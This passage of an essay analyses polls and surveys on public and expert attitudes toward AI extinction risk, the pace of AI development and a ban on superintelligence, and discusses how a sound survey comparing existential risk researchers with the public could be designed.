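| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026 | National sample | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival |

The Yahoo figure comes from SmarterArticles, the Politico figures from Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), and the last from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The rise from 53 to 73 per cent is not evidence of a trend because the questions differ, and people can be somewhat concerned about a possibility without thinking it likely. Both 2026 polls also followed widely reported warnings from people in the industry, so some of the fear may fade. Questions about AI alone cannot show whether the public now worries about it more than about nuclear war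 or climate change.

Even estimates from the same period are hard to reconcile. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and adjusted the results to represent the population. The median was 15 per cent, three times the 5 per cent that Coleman and colleagues' American participants gave for extinction from all causes combined. The most common answer in the Rethink Priorities survey was about 1 per cent, and an estimated 13 per cent of Americans would have said exactly zero.

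The same survey shows that such beliefs can be only weakly connected to everyday concern. An estimated 59 per cent of Americans agreed with a public statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet 68 per cent said they worried about AI's negative effects in daily life only a little or not at all. Agreeing with the statement did not commit respondents to anything, and Rethink Priorities cautions that those who agreed might not support specific policies.

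People also seem more afraid of what others will do with AI than of what AI will do by itself. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents causing harm autonomously. Misuse could also lead to extinction, for example if someone used AI to engineer a pandemic, so this result doesn't quite show that people prioritise near-term problems over extinction. But it does suggest that research focused mainly on AI systems escaping human control would address the less common of these two concerns.

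### What people mean by the end of the world

People interpret a poll question about whether AI will "destroy humanity" in different ways. Matthew Billet, who has studied beliefs about the end of the world, says that some people take it to mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and some the destruction of the Earth. He adds, in remarks quoted in LatestLY's *American apocalypse*, that the transformation sometimes leads to a utopia. When a poll finds that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity, extinction risk researchers therefore cannot assume that all of them fear extinction.

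Billet and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 American adults using a questionnaire they developed to separate different beliefs about the end of the world. According to PsyPost, it measures how soon people expect the end, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think God or another supernatural force will, how much influence they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad.

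People's beliefs about what would cause extinction affect whether they see a reason to prioritize preventing it. Someone who expects a nuclear war has a reason to support arms control. Someone who expects God to end the world at an appointed time may think the end is just as near but that no government could prevent it, and she may not want it prevented if she expects the faithful to be saved. Both could give the same percentage in answer to Coleman and colleagues' question, or to the usual poll question about how likely extinction is. In Elsey and Moss' survey, people named causes, and one of the categories for their answers was religious or supernatural.

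## What technological future the public wants

People can want humanity to survive without wanting the future that the field's founding texts describe. Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this hard to accept. The most direct test would be to ask people how bad it would be if technology permanently stopped advancing. Pollsters have asked easier questions, such as whether a particular technology appeals to people, how fast it should arrive, and whether anyone should build it.

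### Longer lives and enhanced minds

Besides longer lives, transhumanists hope for greater intelligence and more capacity for pleasure. Bostrom thought that permanently ruling out such changes to human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

Some of these hopes appear in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette poll of 2,000 American adults. It was conducted for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all intellectual tasks. They then judged whether each of six benefits was a good or bad reason to develop it.

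| Possible benefit of superhuman AI | Good reason to develop it | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% | 14% |
| Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66% | 13% |
| Competing with other countries | 59% | 19% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% | 22% |
| Space exploration and colonisation | 56% | 19% |
| Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% | 23% |

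The three hopes closest to the techno-utopian approach came last, but more than half of respondents accepted each of them, so individually they do not look like fringe views. However, these answers commit people to very little. In the same poll, 61 per cent said that transforming human society and values was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Since 53 per cent approved of expanding human capabilities and consciousness, at least 14 per cent must have accepted both reasons.

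The fourth item also combines goals that people may value differently. Respondents rated a similar list of reasons to develop "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human experts, and 83 per cent called curing diseases a good one. The share for ending disease, ageing and death was 25 points lower. The fourth item concerned a more powerful AI, but that probably explains little of the drop, because the share for competing with other countries, which was on both lists, hardly changed (60 and 59 per cent). So perhaps a quarter of Americans welcome cures but hesitate about ending ageing and death. Some of them may have hesitated because they thought it impossible, which would reflect a difference in belief rather than in values.

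Respondents who knew more about AI were not more transhumanist. Among those who knew most about what current systems can do, 91 per cent welcomed curing diseases, but only 55 per cent welcomed ending disease, ageing and death. In the least knowledgeable group, the figures were 68 and 55 per cent.

People might also hesitate because they expect the benefits to be shared unfairly. Cremer and Kemp warn that upgrading human bodies could create a biological caste system, with an enhanced elite ruling everyone else. Someone who shares this worry might still take an anti-ageing drug if everyone could get it. To find out, a pollster would have to specify who gets the treatment and what it costs.

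### Space

The 56 per cent who accepted "space exploration and colonisation" as a good reason could have had very different things in mind. A person can support sending a robotic probe to one of Jupiter's moons but see no point in a city on Mars. The answer is therefore weak evidence of support for settlement, which adds the enormous numbers of future lives to Bostrom's estimates. It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that people's median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million, since a population that small would need only a small part of one planet.

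Unlike space settlement, watching for asteroids protects people on Earth. A quarter of British adults named asteroids and other cosmic events among the most likely causes of extinction, so many people have a reason to support looking for them, whatever they think about living in space. A researcher who agreed with Ord that asteroids are a small part of the total danger, but cared a great deal about the extra lives that settlement could make possible, could rank settlement above asteroid detection. A member of the public who feared asteroids could easily do the reverse. Asking both groups to divide a fixed budget between detection and settlement would help separate the wish for safety from the wish to expand.

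### How fast AI should develop

Far more polls cover AI. In the next table, the 2023 figures come from Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The 2025 figures come from The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The 2026 figures come from Blaze Media, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. All the respondents were American.

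| Poll | Date | Choice | More caution | Less caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | 2023 | Slow AI down, or speed it up | 72% | 8% |
| Axios Harris | 2025 | Get AI right even if it is slower, or advance rapidly despite errors | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News | December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| Politico and Public First | September 2026 | Pause AI development, or continue it | 48% | 31% |
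| Reuters and Ipsos | September 2026 | Slowing AI is a good thing, or a bad thing | 55% | 13% |
| Reuters and Ipsos | September 2026 | Make AI safe and responsible, or stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% | 23% |
| AP-NORC | Published October 2026 | AI is developing too fast, or about right or too slowly | 64% | 35% |

The cautious option is the most popular in every poll, but its share varies from 48 to about 80 per cent. Support is highest when the option sounds sensible and has little downside, since hardly anyone favours developing a powerful technology carelessly. It is lowest for a pause, which has an obvious downside. Reuters and Ipsos put two questions to the same 1,277 people, and the cautious share differed by 18 points between them, so the lower figures for 2026 do not show that people have become more relaxed since 2023. About a third of those asked about slowing AI were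 unsure or gave no answer, and few of the rest opposed slowing it.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. None of the choices in the table mentions the drawbacks of a slowdown, such as delayed medical treatments. People who expect such benefits soon might accept less delay than these polls suggest.

### Whether anyone should build superintelligence

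The poll for the Future of Life Institute also asked how superhuman AI should be developed, if at all. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasises that 64 per cent thought it should never be built, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides these into the 30 per cent who said never and the 34 per cent who said only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

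The difference between the two answers matters a lot for Cremer and Kemp's claim. A permanent ban on superhuman AI would probably keep humanity from ever reaching the greatest feasible control over nature, so the 30 per cent who support one seem willing to accept something close to what Bostrom called a catastrophe, though some of them may believe that such AI could never be safe. The 34 per cent do not object to superhuman AI if it is developed safely. A further 16 per cent would let companies build it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. On these figures, most Americans have not rejected an extremely advanced future, but most do not want anyone to rush towards it.

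Max Tegmark, a physicist, AI researcher and president of the Future of Life Institute, summarised the poll by claiming that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure includes everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted superintelligence as quickly as possible, so it also counts people who were unsure and the roughly 11 per cent who were content with normal business processes.

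The poll has other limits. The institute opposes the development of superintelligence and released the results alongside a public call for a ban. But the description respondents read was fairly balanced, mentioning both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Respondents also rated several approaches to AI separately, so they could support conflicting ones. Seventy-three per cent favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent favoured an immediate pause, so at least 37 per cent backed both.

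An older poll suggests that the resistance is not new. In September 2023, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, 63 per cent of American voters said that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. The question came from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and does not specify whether "prevent" means forever.

### How AI experts compare with the public

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared the public's views on AI with those of experts in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 5,410 American adults, drawn from a random sample of addresses, and 1,013 experts, found through the programmes of 21 AI conferences.

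| View | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| More worried that government will regulate AI too little than too much | About 60% | 56% |

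The first row is a forecast, so much of the difference could come from different beliefs about what will happen. The experts were less worried about unemployment, which is consistent with their expecting less of it. But they were more pessimistic about truck drivers, with 62 per cent expecting fewer jobs, compared with 33 per cent of the public. The last row shows that people can be enthusiastic about a technology and still want the government to control it.

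*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring values. In the study, 1,100 German adults and 119 academic AI experts each rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. One question asked whether they would consider the development positive or negative if it came true. This removes disagreement about whether the development will happen, though people could still expect different consequences from it.

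On a scale from −100 to +100 for how good the developments would be, the average rating was −4.0 among experts and −19.7 among the public. Although experts were less negative on average, the statements they liked most were generally the ones the public liked most (the correlation was 0.855). The two groups agreed less about how likely the developments were (the correlation was 0.734).

Some individual statements reveal sharper differences.

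| In ten years, AI … | Experts' rating | Public's rating |
|---|---|---|
| can optimise itself | +29.0 | −9.5 |
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | +24.6 | −14.6 |
| destroys many jobs | +2.9 | −33.5 |
| controls hybrids of humans and technology | −3.0 | −24.1 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −50.8 | −45.8 |
| destroys humanity | −80.8 | −43.4 |

Experts were fairly relaxed about AI overtaking people and destroying jobs, unlike the public, but they rated the end of humanity much more negatively than the public did. Brauner and colleagues write that the public was more negative about AI destroying humanity, but their published ratings show the opposite. The public's milder rating is weak evidence that Germans hardly mind extinction, because the public's ratings generally stayed closer to the middle of the scale and some people may have answered without much thought. The experts'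 figures are also uncertain, since only about 25 of them rated each statement.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how strongly perceived risks and benefits predicted each person's overall rating. Benefits counted about twice as much as risks among the public and about three times as much among experts. This might reflect a difference in values, with experts more willing to accept risk for the sake of progress. People who know AI well might also think they could manage the risks.

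Both studies surveyed AI experts, and neither reports the views of existential risk researchers separately. Pew's experts had spoken or published at AI conferences, on subjects from business to ethics. Brauner and colleagues began with their own academic contacts and recent authors in the field, and 77 of their 119 experts lived in Germany. AI experts expect more good from AI than the public does, but existential risk researchers might expect less than the public, since they study how AI might kill everyone. Neither survey shows that existential risk researchers are more enthusiastic about technology than everyone else.

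### How the field's position on slowing AI has changed

In 2021, Cremer and Kemp complained that leading texts preferred building safe AI to delaying it, and they blamed an assumption called technological determinism. On this view, someone will eventually invent every powerful technology, so trying to stop one is futile. People can only influence the order, by speeding up protective inventions and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp replied that governments have abandoned technologies before. For example, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 treaty against such uses of weather modification seems to have curtailed further research.

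Cremer and Kemp also noticed that existential risk researchers were, inconsistently, often willing to stop dangerous experiments in biology but not in AI. A ban might be easier to enforce in biology, though Cremer and Kemp had seen no convincing argument for this. Another possible explanation they offered is that AI is central to the techno-utopian future, while experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not. If so, researchers opposed pausing AI because they wanted what it would bring.

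Parts of the field now support a ban on developing superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for one. As quoted by Transformer, the statement said the ban should stay until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Five Nobel laureates and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. The second condition partly meets the critics' demands, because it would give the public a veto even if scientists declared the technology safe.

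The institute is one of the best-known organisations concerned with existential risk, and its position clearly differs from the one Cremer and Kemp described. But a list of signatures shows who agrees with a proposal, not what share of researchers do. Calls for restraint in 2026 came partly from industry. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published a post in September favouring a slowdown, and Blaze Media reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also supported pacing AI development. Their companies build AI systems, so their statements are poor evidence of what existential risk researchers recommend. Pacing development is also a much weaker demand than prohibiting it.

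People can change which policy they support without changing their values. Suppose humanity could last another billion years and every year is equally valuable. Delaying superintelligence by ten years would then lose at most one hundred-millionth of the future's value. A total utilitarian who wants a technologically mature civilisation would accept the delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million, and would object only to a ban that might become permanent. Researchers who once opposed a pause and now support one may therefore want the same distant future as before, and may have changed their minds about how dangerous AI is or whether governments could stop it.

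In a comment released with the statement, the actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and saw no need to pursue it. He appears to doubt the goal itself, but someone with techno-utopian hopes could have signed the same statement.

The statement's proposed policy is close to what most Americans told pollsters they wanted. The 34 per cent who would allow superhuman AI only once people could control it hold roughly the same position as the signatories, and the 30 per cent who would never allow it go further. The 2023 poll had already found that a majority favoured preventing superintelligence, so the institute's call seems to have brought part of the field closer to the public, at least in the United States.

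The public and people who prioritize existential risk may not have been far apart on AI to begin with. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, found that more Americans supported than opposed developing AI and that an overwhelming majority wanted it carefully managed. This was close to Ord's recommendation a year later to build AI but invest in making it safe. The public may have become more wary after people began using chatbots, or may only seem more wary because pollsters started to offer slowing down as an option.

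### The same policy for different reasons

If the public wants slower AI development because they fear for their jobs and researchers want it because they fear extinction, their agreement may not last. The best recent evidence on the public's reasons is an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, which used a probability sample of 2,545 adults. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the share of respondents who saw a high risk of each consequence of AI.

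| Possible consequence of AI's growth | Share seeing a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide things without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Twice as many people saw a high risk of job losses as of extinction. In the AP-NORC poll from about the same time, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. Even if everyone who saw a high risk of extinction was among them, about half of that 64 per cent would have had other reasons, or would have been worried by a smaller risk. (The comparison is rough, because the two polls had different respondents.)

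In Bryson Gillette's poll, extinction tied with loss of control as the most widely accepted reason not to build superhuman AI, at 66 per cent. This can be reconciled with the earlier result, because respondents were judging whether possible extinction would be a good reason, and a person can agree that it would be while thinking it unlikely. Together, the two results suggest that most Americans share the researchers' view that a risk of extinction is a reason to hold back, but that only a minority think the risk is high.

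Many people have more than one concern about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In the Associated Press story published by the Los Angeles Times, Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, said he worried mainly about job losses, including his own, but he also mentioned the killer robots in *The Terminator*. Many people also distrust AI companies. According to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), large majorities believe that these companies encourage people to use AI in order to gain power and replace workers.

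People's reasons start to matter when a policy addresses the danger to jobs or the danger of extinction, but not both. The table compares a person who worries only about jobs with one who worries only about extinction.

| Policy | Worried about jobs | Worried about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training more powerful AI, but let businesses use existing systems freely | Little help, since existing systems can replace workers | Supports it |
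| Tax companies that replace workers with AI, but leave AI research alone | Supports it | Little help |
| Refuse permission for a local data centre, which a company then builds abroad | May support it for other local reasons | Little help |
| Lift a ban on superintelligence once scientists agree that it is safe | Opposes it, since safe AI could do every job | Supports it |

The last row is the most awkward for the coalition behind the 2025 statement. If researchers found a way to control superintelligence, people who fear only extinction would no longer have a reason to support the ban, but a truck driver would have as much to lose as before. Public buy-in would then become the main obstacle to lifting the ban, and some of the researchers who asked for that condition might regret it.

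## How surveys could establish a gap

People who fear unemployment and people who fear extinction can support the same AI policy, so comparing two groups' policy preferences cannot establish a gap in values. To establish one, a survey team would have to ask existential risk researchers and the public the same questions, worded so that different beliefs alone could not explain different answers.

### What a sound comparison needs

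The survey team should draw the researchers from a list it compiles by a published rule before anyone answers. The rule might include everyone who has published at least two works on existential risk in the past five years, or who holds a research post at one of a named set of institutes. It would cover people like Kuhlemann, who does not think extinction is vastly worse than lesser disasters, and leave out donors, forum readers and most AI engineers. The team also needs a way to decide doubtful cases. For the 2022 forecasting tournament, two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements, according to a footnote quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The same procedure would work for a list, although the tournament used it only on people who had applied to take part.

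Surveys of the public should use a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The Pew Research Center drew one for its AI survey by picking home addresses at random. The online platform Prolific cannot supply one, because its members chose to join. Weighting can correct for having too many young people, but not for traits that nobody measured, such as an unusual interest in human extinction. The sample also has to cover several countries, since extinction would affect every country.

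Both groups need to answer the same questions at about the same time. AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent in 2023 for the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and a Harvard audience gave about 50 per cent in 2026. But as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges, the audience answered a different question. They had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from seven ranges, while the researchers typed a number. AI had also advanced a great deal between the two surveys.

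Finally, the questions have to state the facts, such as whether the survivors of a catastrophe would recover, so that nobody mistakes different beliefs for different values. The table compares four existing studies against these requirements.

| Study | Researchers from a list | Probability sample of the public | Countries | Same questions for both groups | Facts held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
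| Schubert and colleagues, 2019 | No, volunteers who put existential risk first | No | UK and US | Yes | Only in the utopia version |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | No, experts who applied | No, college graduates online | Mostly UK and US | Similar | Not applicable, as it measured beliefs |
| McClain and colleagues, 2025 | A list, but of AI experts | Yes | US | Yes, for many | No |
| Coleman and colleagues, 2026 | None surveyed | No | US and China | – | No |

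McClain and colleagues used the best sample of the public, and Schubert and colleagues asked the question closest to the dispute. A better study could combine that sample and question, but would have to avoid several mistakes seen in earlier surveys.

### Percentages, odds and wording

The most dramatic of these involves the form of the answer. Alongside the tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. It later showed people from the same sample the probabilities of some familiar events and asked them to give their answer as "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Karger gives the median answers in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published.

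| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With 8 billion people alive, a 5 per cent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government could hardly base a budget on answers that vary this much.

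The institute introduced the odds and the examples at the same time, so it isn't clear which changed people's answers. Karger reports that when it later removed the smallest examples from the list, several people chose the smallest one left. They may have meant only that extinction is very unlikely. Percentages can mislead in the other direction. Karger mentions that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI but put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 15 per cent.

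A reader of the institute's announcement proposed an experiment to separate the effect of the answer format from that of the examples. One group would answer in percentages after seeing examples of tiny probabilities, such as 0.0003 per cent for lightning. Another would answer in odds after seeing examples of much larger ones, such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die. If the format matters more, the second group should give lower estimates, and if the examples matter more, the first group should.

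Having researchers and the public answer in the same form would not solve the problem. Most of the tournament's experts had thought about these risks before, so a member of the institute's staff expected the change of form to affect them less than it affected the public. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the change on the experts. If it did, the experts' estimate might stay near 6 per cent while the public's fell to 1 in 15 million, and two groups that had seemed to agree would appear to disagree. A survey should therefore assign each form at random within both groups, and claim a belief gap only if it appears with both forms.

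Very low percentage estimates have little room to err downwards. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this as an end-of-scale effect, in which estimates of near-zero probabilities tend to be too high. Suppose ten people all believe that the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent, but one of them carelessly writes 10. Their average answer becomes about 1.1 per cent, eleven times what any of them believes. The median would still be 0.1 per cent, so it is the better summary here, but it would also be too high if most people rounded up.

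*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a test of whether wording affects people's estimates of extinction risk. It surveyed 395 Americans, recruited in July 2018 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Some were asked how likely humans were to "go extinct" and others how likely they were to "be wiped out". The estimates did not differ significantly, even though the second phrase sounds more violent. With only about 200 people per version, the survey could have missed a modest effect.

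The labels on the answers may matter more. In a 2013 survey of 2,073 people in four countries, Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley labelled the lowest option, 1 in 100, "No chance, almost no chance" and 2 in 10 "Slight possibility". Of their respondents, 24 per cent put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50 per cent or more, compared with 13 per cent in the 2018 survey, where people typed their own numbers. The samples and dates also differed, so the labels may explain only some of the difference.

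Asking when extinction will happen can also give a very different impression of how worried people are than asking how likely it is. Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 3.1 per cent of participants expected extinction within 100 years. In their own samples, about three quarters gave it at least a 1 per cent chance this century. The two results are compatible, because someone who thinks the chance is 5 per cent should expect extinction later, if at all.

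Open questions avoid suggesting an answer, but somebody has to interpret the replies. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* asks much the same open question as Elsey and Moss and counts how many people name AI. It accepts "robots" and "computers" but not "technology". Researchers are more likely to use the precise term, so a strict rule could exaggerate how much their fears differ from the public's. The people who classify the replies should not know which group wrote them.

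### Scale, improvised answers and self-selection

Many people give similar answers about harms of very different sizes. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the destruction of a city of one million. Someone who judged only by the number of deaths, and who would make the city disaster society's highest priority at a 50 per cent chance, should do the same for extinction at about 0.006 per cent. But when Coleman and colleagues asked people about such a city first, the median threshold for extinction was still 9.5 per cent. No possible threshold for the city would make that proportionate, because it would have to be 76,000 per cent.

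This is not necessarily a mistake, since people may believe that society should not neglect everything else to prevent an unlikely disaster, however large. To find out, a survey could ask separate groups about disasters of different sizes. If the group asked about a billion deaths gives almost the same answers as the group asked about a million, the survey is not measuring how much people value lives.

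Asking the same people about several sizes is a weaker test than asking different people about each, because people can adjust their answers to look consistent. The 2018 survey found median extinction estimates of 1 per cent for the next 50 years, 5 per cent for 100 years and 20 per cent for 500. A constant risk of 5 per cent per century would give about 2.5, 5 and 23 per cent, so the answers look fairly sensible, but everyone answered all three questions. One reader suggested comparing only each person's first answer, which is possible because the questions were in random order.

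Some respondents may not have had an opinion before they were asked. Spencer Greenberg ran several surveys on Mechanical Turk in 2017, and two samples of over 200 people who saw the same wording gave median estimates of 1 per cent and 0.00001 per cent for the chance of extinction within 50 years. The average estimate was much steadier, between 11 and 18 per cent across his surveys. The instability is therefore at the bottom of the scale, where people who thought extinction very unlikely had little reason to choose one tiny number over another.

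In the 2018 survey, 49 of the 395 respondents volunteered that they rarely or never thought about extinction. Even so, respondents' median confidence in their estimates for the next century was 65 out of 100. But a person can be sure that extinction is "very unlikely" and write 1 per cent only because it is the smallest number that comes to mind. Repeating the question a few weeks later would test the estimates better than asking people how confident they are.

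Self-selection affects both sides of the comparison. The 2018 survey appeared on Mechanical Turk under the title "Risk to humanity", which may have attracted people who already worried about it. In the tournament, 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk are unusually open to strange ideas, and suggested comparing them with academics in unrelated fields who agreed to commit as much time.

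Even a survey sent to every researcher in the field could mislead if most of them ignored it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers reply, and 80 per cent of those find extinction uniquely bad. If only 50 per cent of the other 700 do, the true figure for the field is 59 per cent. The survey would be off by 21 points, much more than chance is likely to cause with 300 replies. A short questionnaire, a neutral title and a decent payment would help, and so would checking whether people who replied only after several reminders gave different answers.

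### Which tool answers which question

Survey researchers have several ways to ask what people value. These methods measure different things, so the choice of method can affect whether a survey finds a gap.

| Tool | What respondents do | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Rate one outcome or statement | Do people think extinction is bad? | What they would give up to prevent it |
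| Best-worst ranking | Choose the most and least important issue from several short lists | Does preventing extinction rank above health care? | Whether the lowest issue matters at all |
| Choice experiment | Choose between programmes that differ in several ways | How many present lives is a lower risk of extinction worth? | Whether they believe the facts they were given |
| Willingness to pay | Say what they would pay for a measure | Would taxpayers cover its cost? | Whether a low offer reflects values, doubts or a low income |
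| Trade-off between groups of people | Choose which group to save | Do future lives count as much as present ones? | What they would do if money were also at stake |
| Deliberative poll | Answer before and after balanced information and discussion | What would people think if they knew more? | Whether people who did not take part would agree |

Rating scales are the easiest survey format to misread. Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not better) to 7 (definitely better). Caviola and colleagues later asked a similar question, and their averages ranged from 4.74 to 5.64 on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Someone who firmly believes that adding a happy person makes no difference should answer 1 on the earlier scale and 4 on the later one, so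 the averages measure different things even though they look comparable.

Ratings also let people call everything important. The 2018 respondents thought that preventing extinction should be a much higher priority for the government than it was (a median of 6.2 out of 10, compared with 2.5), but one reader pointed out that they might have said the same about education or health care. Best-worst ranking prevents this by having respondents pick the most and least important issues from short lists. If extinction appears in ten lists, and a respondent picks it as most important in five and least important in two, its score is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. Researchers can compare this score with any other issue's, but it may reflect the respondent's beliefs as much as her values.

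A choice experiment can do more to separate the two because respondents are told each programme's effects. Suppose they are on average indifferent between saving 100 million people for certain and lowering the chance of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If only the 8 billion people now alive counted, the lower risk would be worth 80 million lives. The other 20 million reflect whatever else respondents think extinction would destroy. Since the risk falls by one percentage point, they value this further loss as highly as 2 billion lives. A researcher who counted all of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives would value the same reduction at 100 trillion lives and choose it in every pair, so the experiment could show only that her figure was very high.

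Willingness to pay is a poor way to compare researchers' values with the public's, though it suits a government setting a budget. Two people with the same values may offer different sums because one is richer or doubts that the measure will work. A survey also needs to check whether people would pay more for a larger reduction in risk. If one group would pay $20 to lower the risk by one in a million and another would pay $20 to lower it by ten in a million, the sums probably express general approval of lowering the risk rather than the value people place on each reduction.

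Survey questions about trade-offs between groups of people don't involve money. In addition to Parfit's question, Schubert and colleagues asked people who prioritize existential risk to choose between preventing a painless extinction and preventing a catastrophe that would kill half of humanity, after which humanity would recover and live for a very long time. They also asked these people whether they would support a political party that worked to prevent the first disaster or one that worked to prevent the second, and what government leaders ought to do. Asking the public all three questions would show whether people who personally fear one disaster more also want the state to prioritize it.

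### Whether considered views are stable

Much of the dispute is about what people would think on reflection, and the evidence seems to conflict. Coleman and colleagues failed to change people's priorities with the question about the city and a lesson in expected value. But in experiments by Schubert and colleagues, a few sentences about humanity's long-term future doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad.

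Both results could be true of the same people. Schubert and colleagues measured how bad people judge extinction to be, and Coleman and colleagues measured how people would divide limited resources. Someone can think extinction is uniquely bad and still put health care first because she doubts that anyone knows how to prevent it.

Neither team surveyed its participants again later, so neither tested whether their answers were stable. If people change their answer after a reminder, this shows that the reminder affected them. To call the new answer their considered view, one would want to know whether they would still give it after hearing a good argument for the other side, and after a few months had passed.

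The tournament lasted longer, but it tested beliefs. Karger says that the experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 per cent and the superforecasters' from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent. The difference between the groups more than halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high, down from twelve times. Whether this counts as agreement depends on the measure, so a survey team should choose one in advance. Karger also warns that news during the tournament could have caused the change.

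A Harvard event in March 2026 gives a small example of what happens when people hear arguments in person. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger from advanced AI. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and took questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed the same survey before and after the event.

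The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Newcomers were the most likely to change their minds. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs and 2 lowered them.

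This is limited evidence that the public would come to share researchers' priorities. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them did not complete both surveys. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him. Soares and Kestin also ran the study themselves. The main question was about the probability of a catastrophe, so the higher estimates show a change in belief rather than in priorities. Nobody checked whether that change lasted. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts is a reason to record, in any survey about existential risk, how familiar people are with the subject.

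A deliberative poll could avoid most of these weaknesses. The organisers would invite a random sample, let critics and defenders of the field approve the briefing material, and compare the participants with similar people who received no information. They would repeat the questions several months later. Existential risk researchers could answer the same questions, since reading about the public's reasons might change their minds too.

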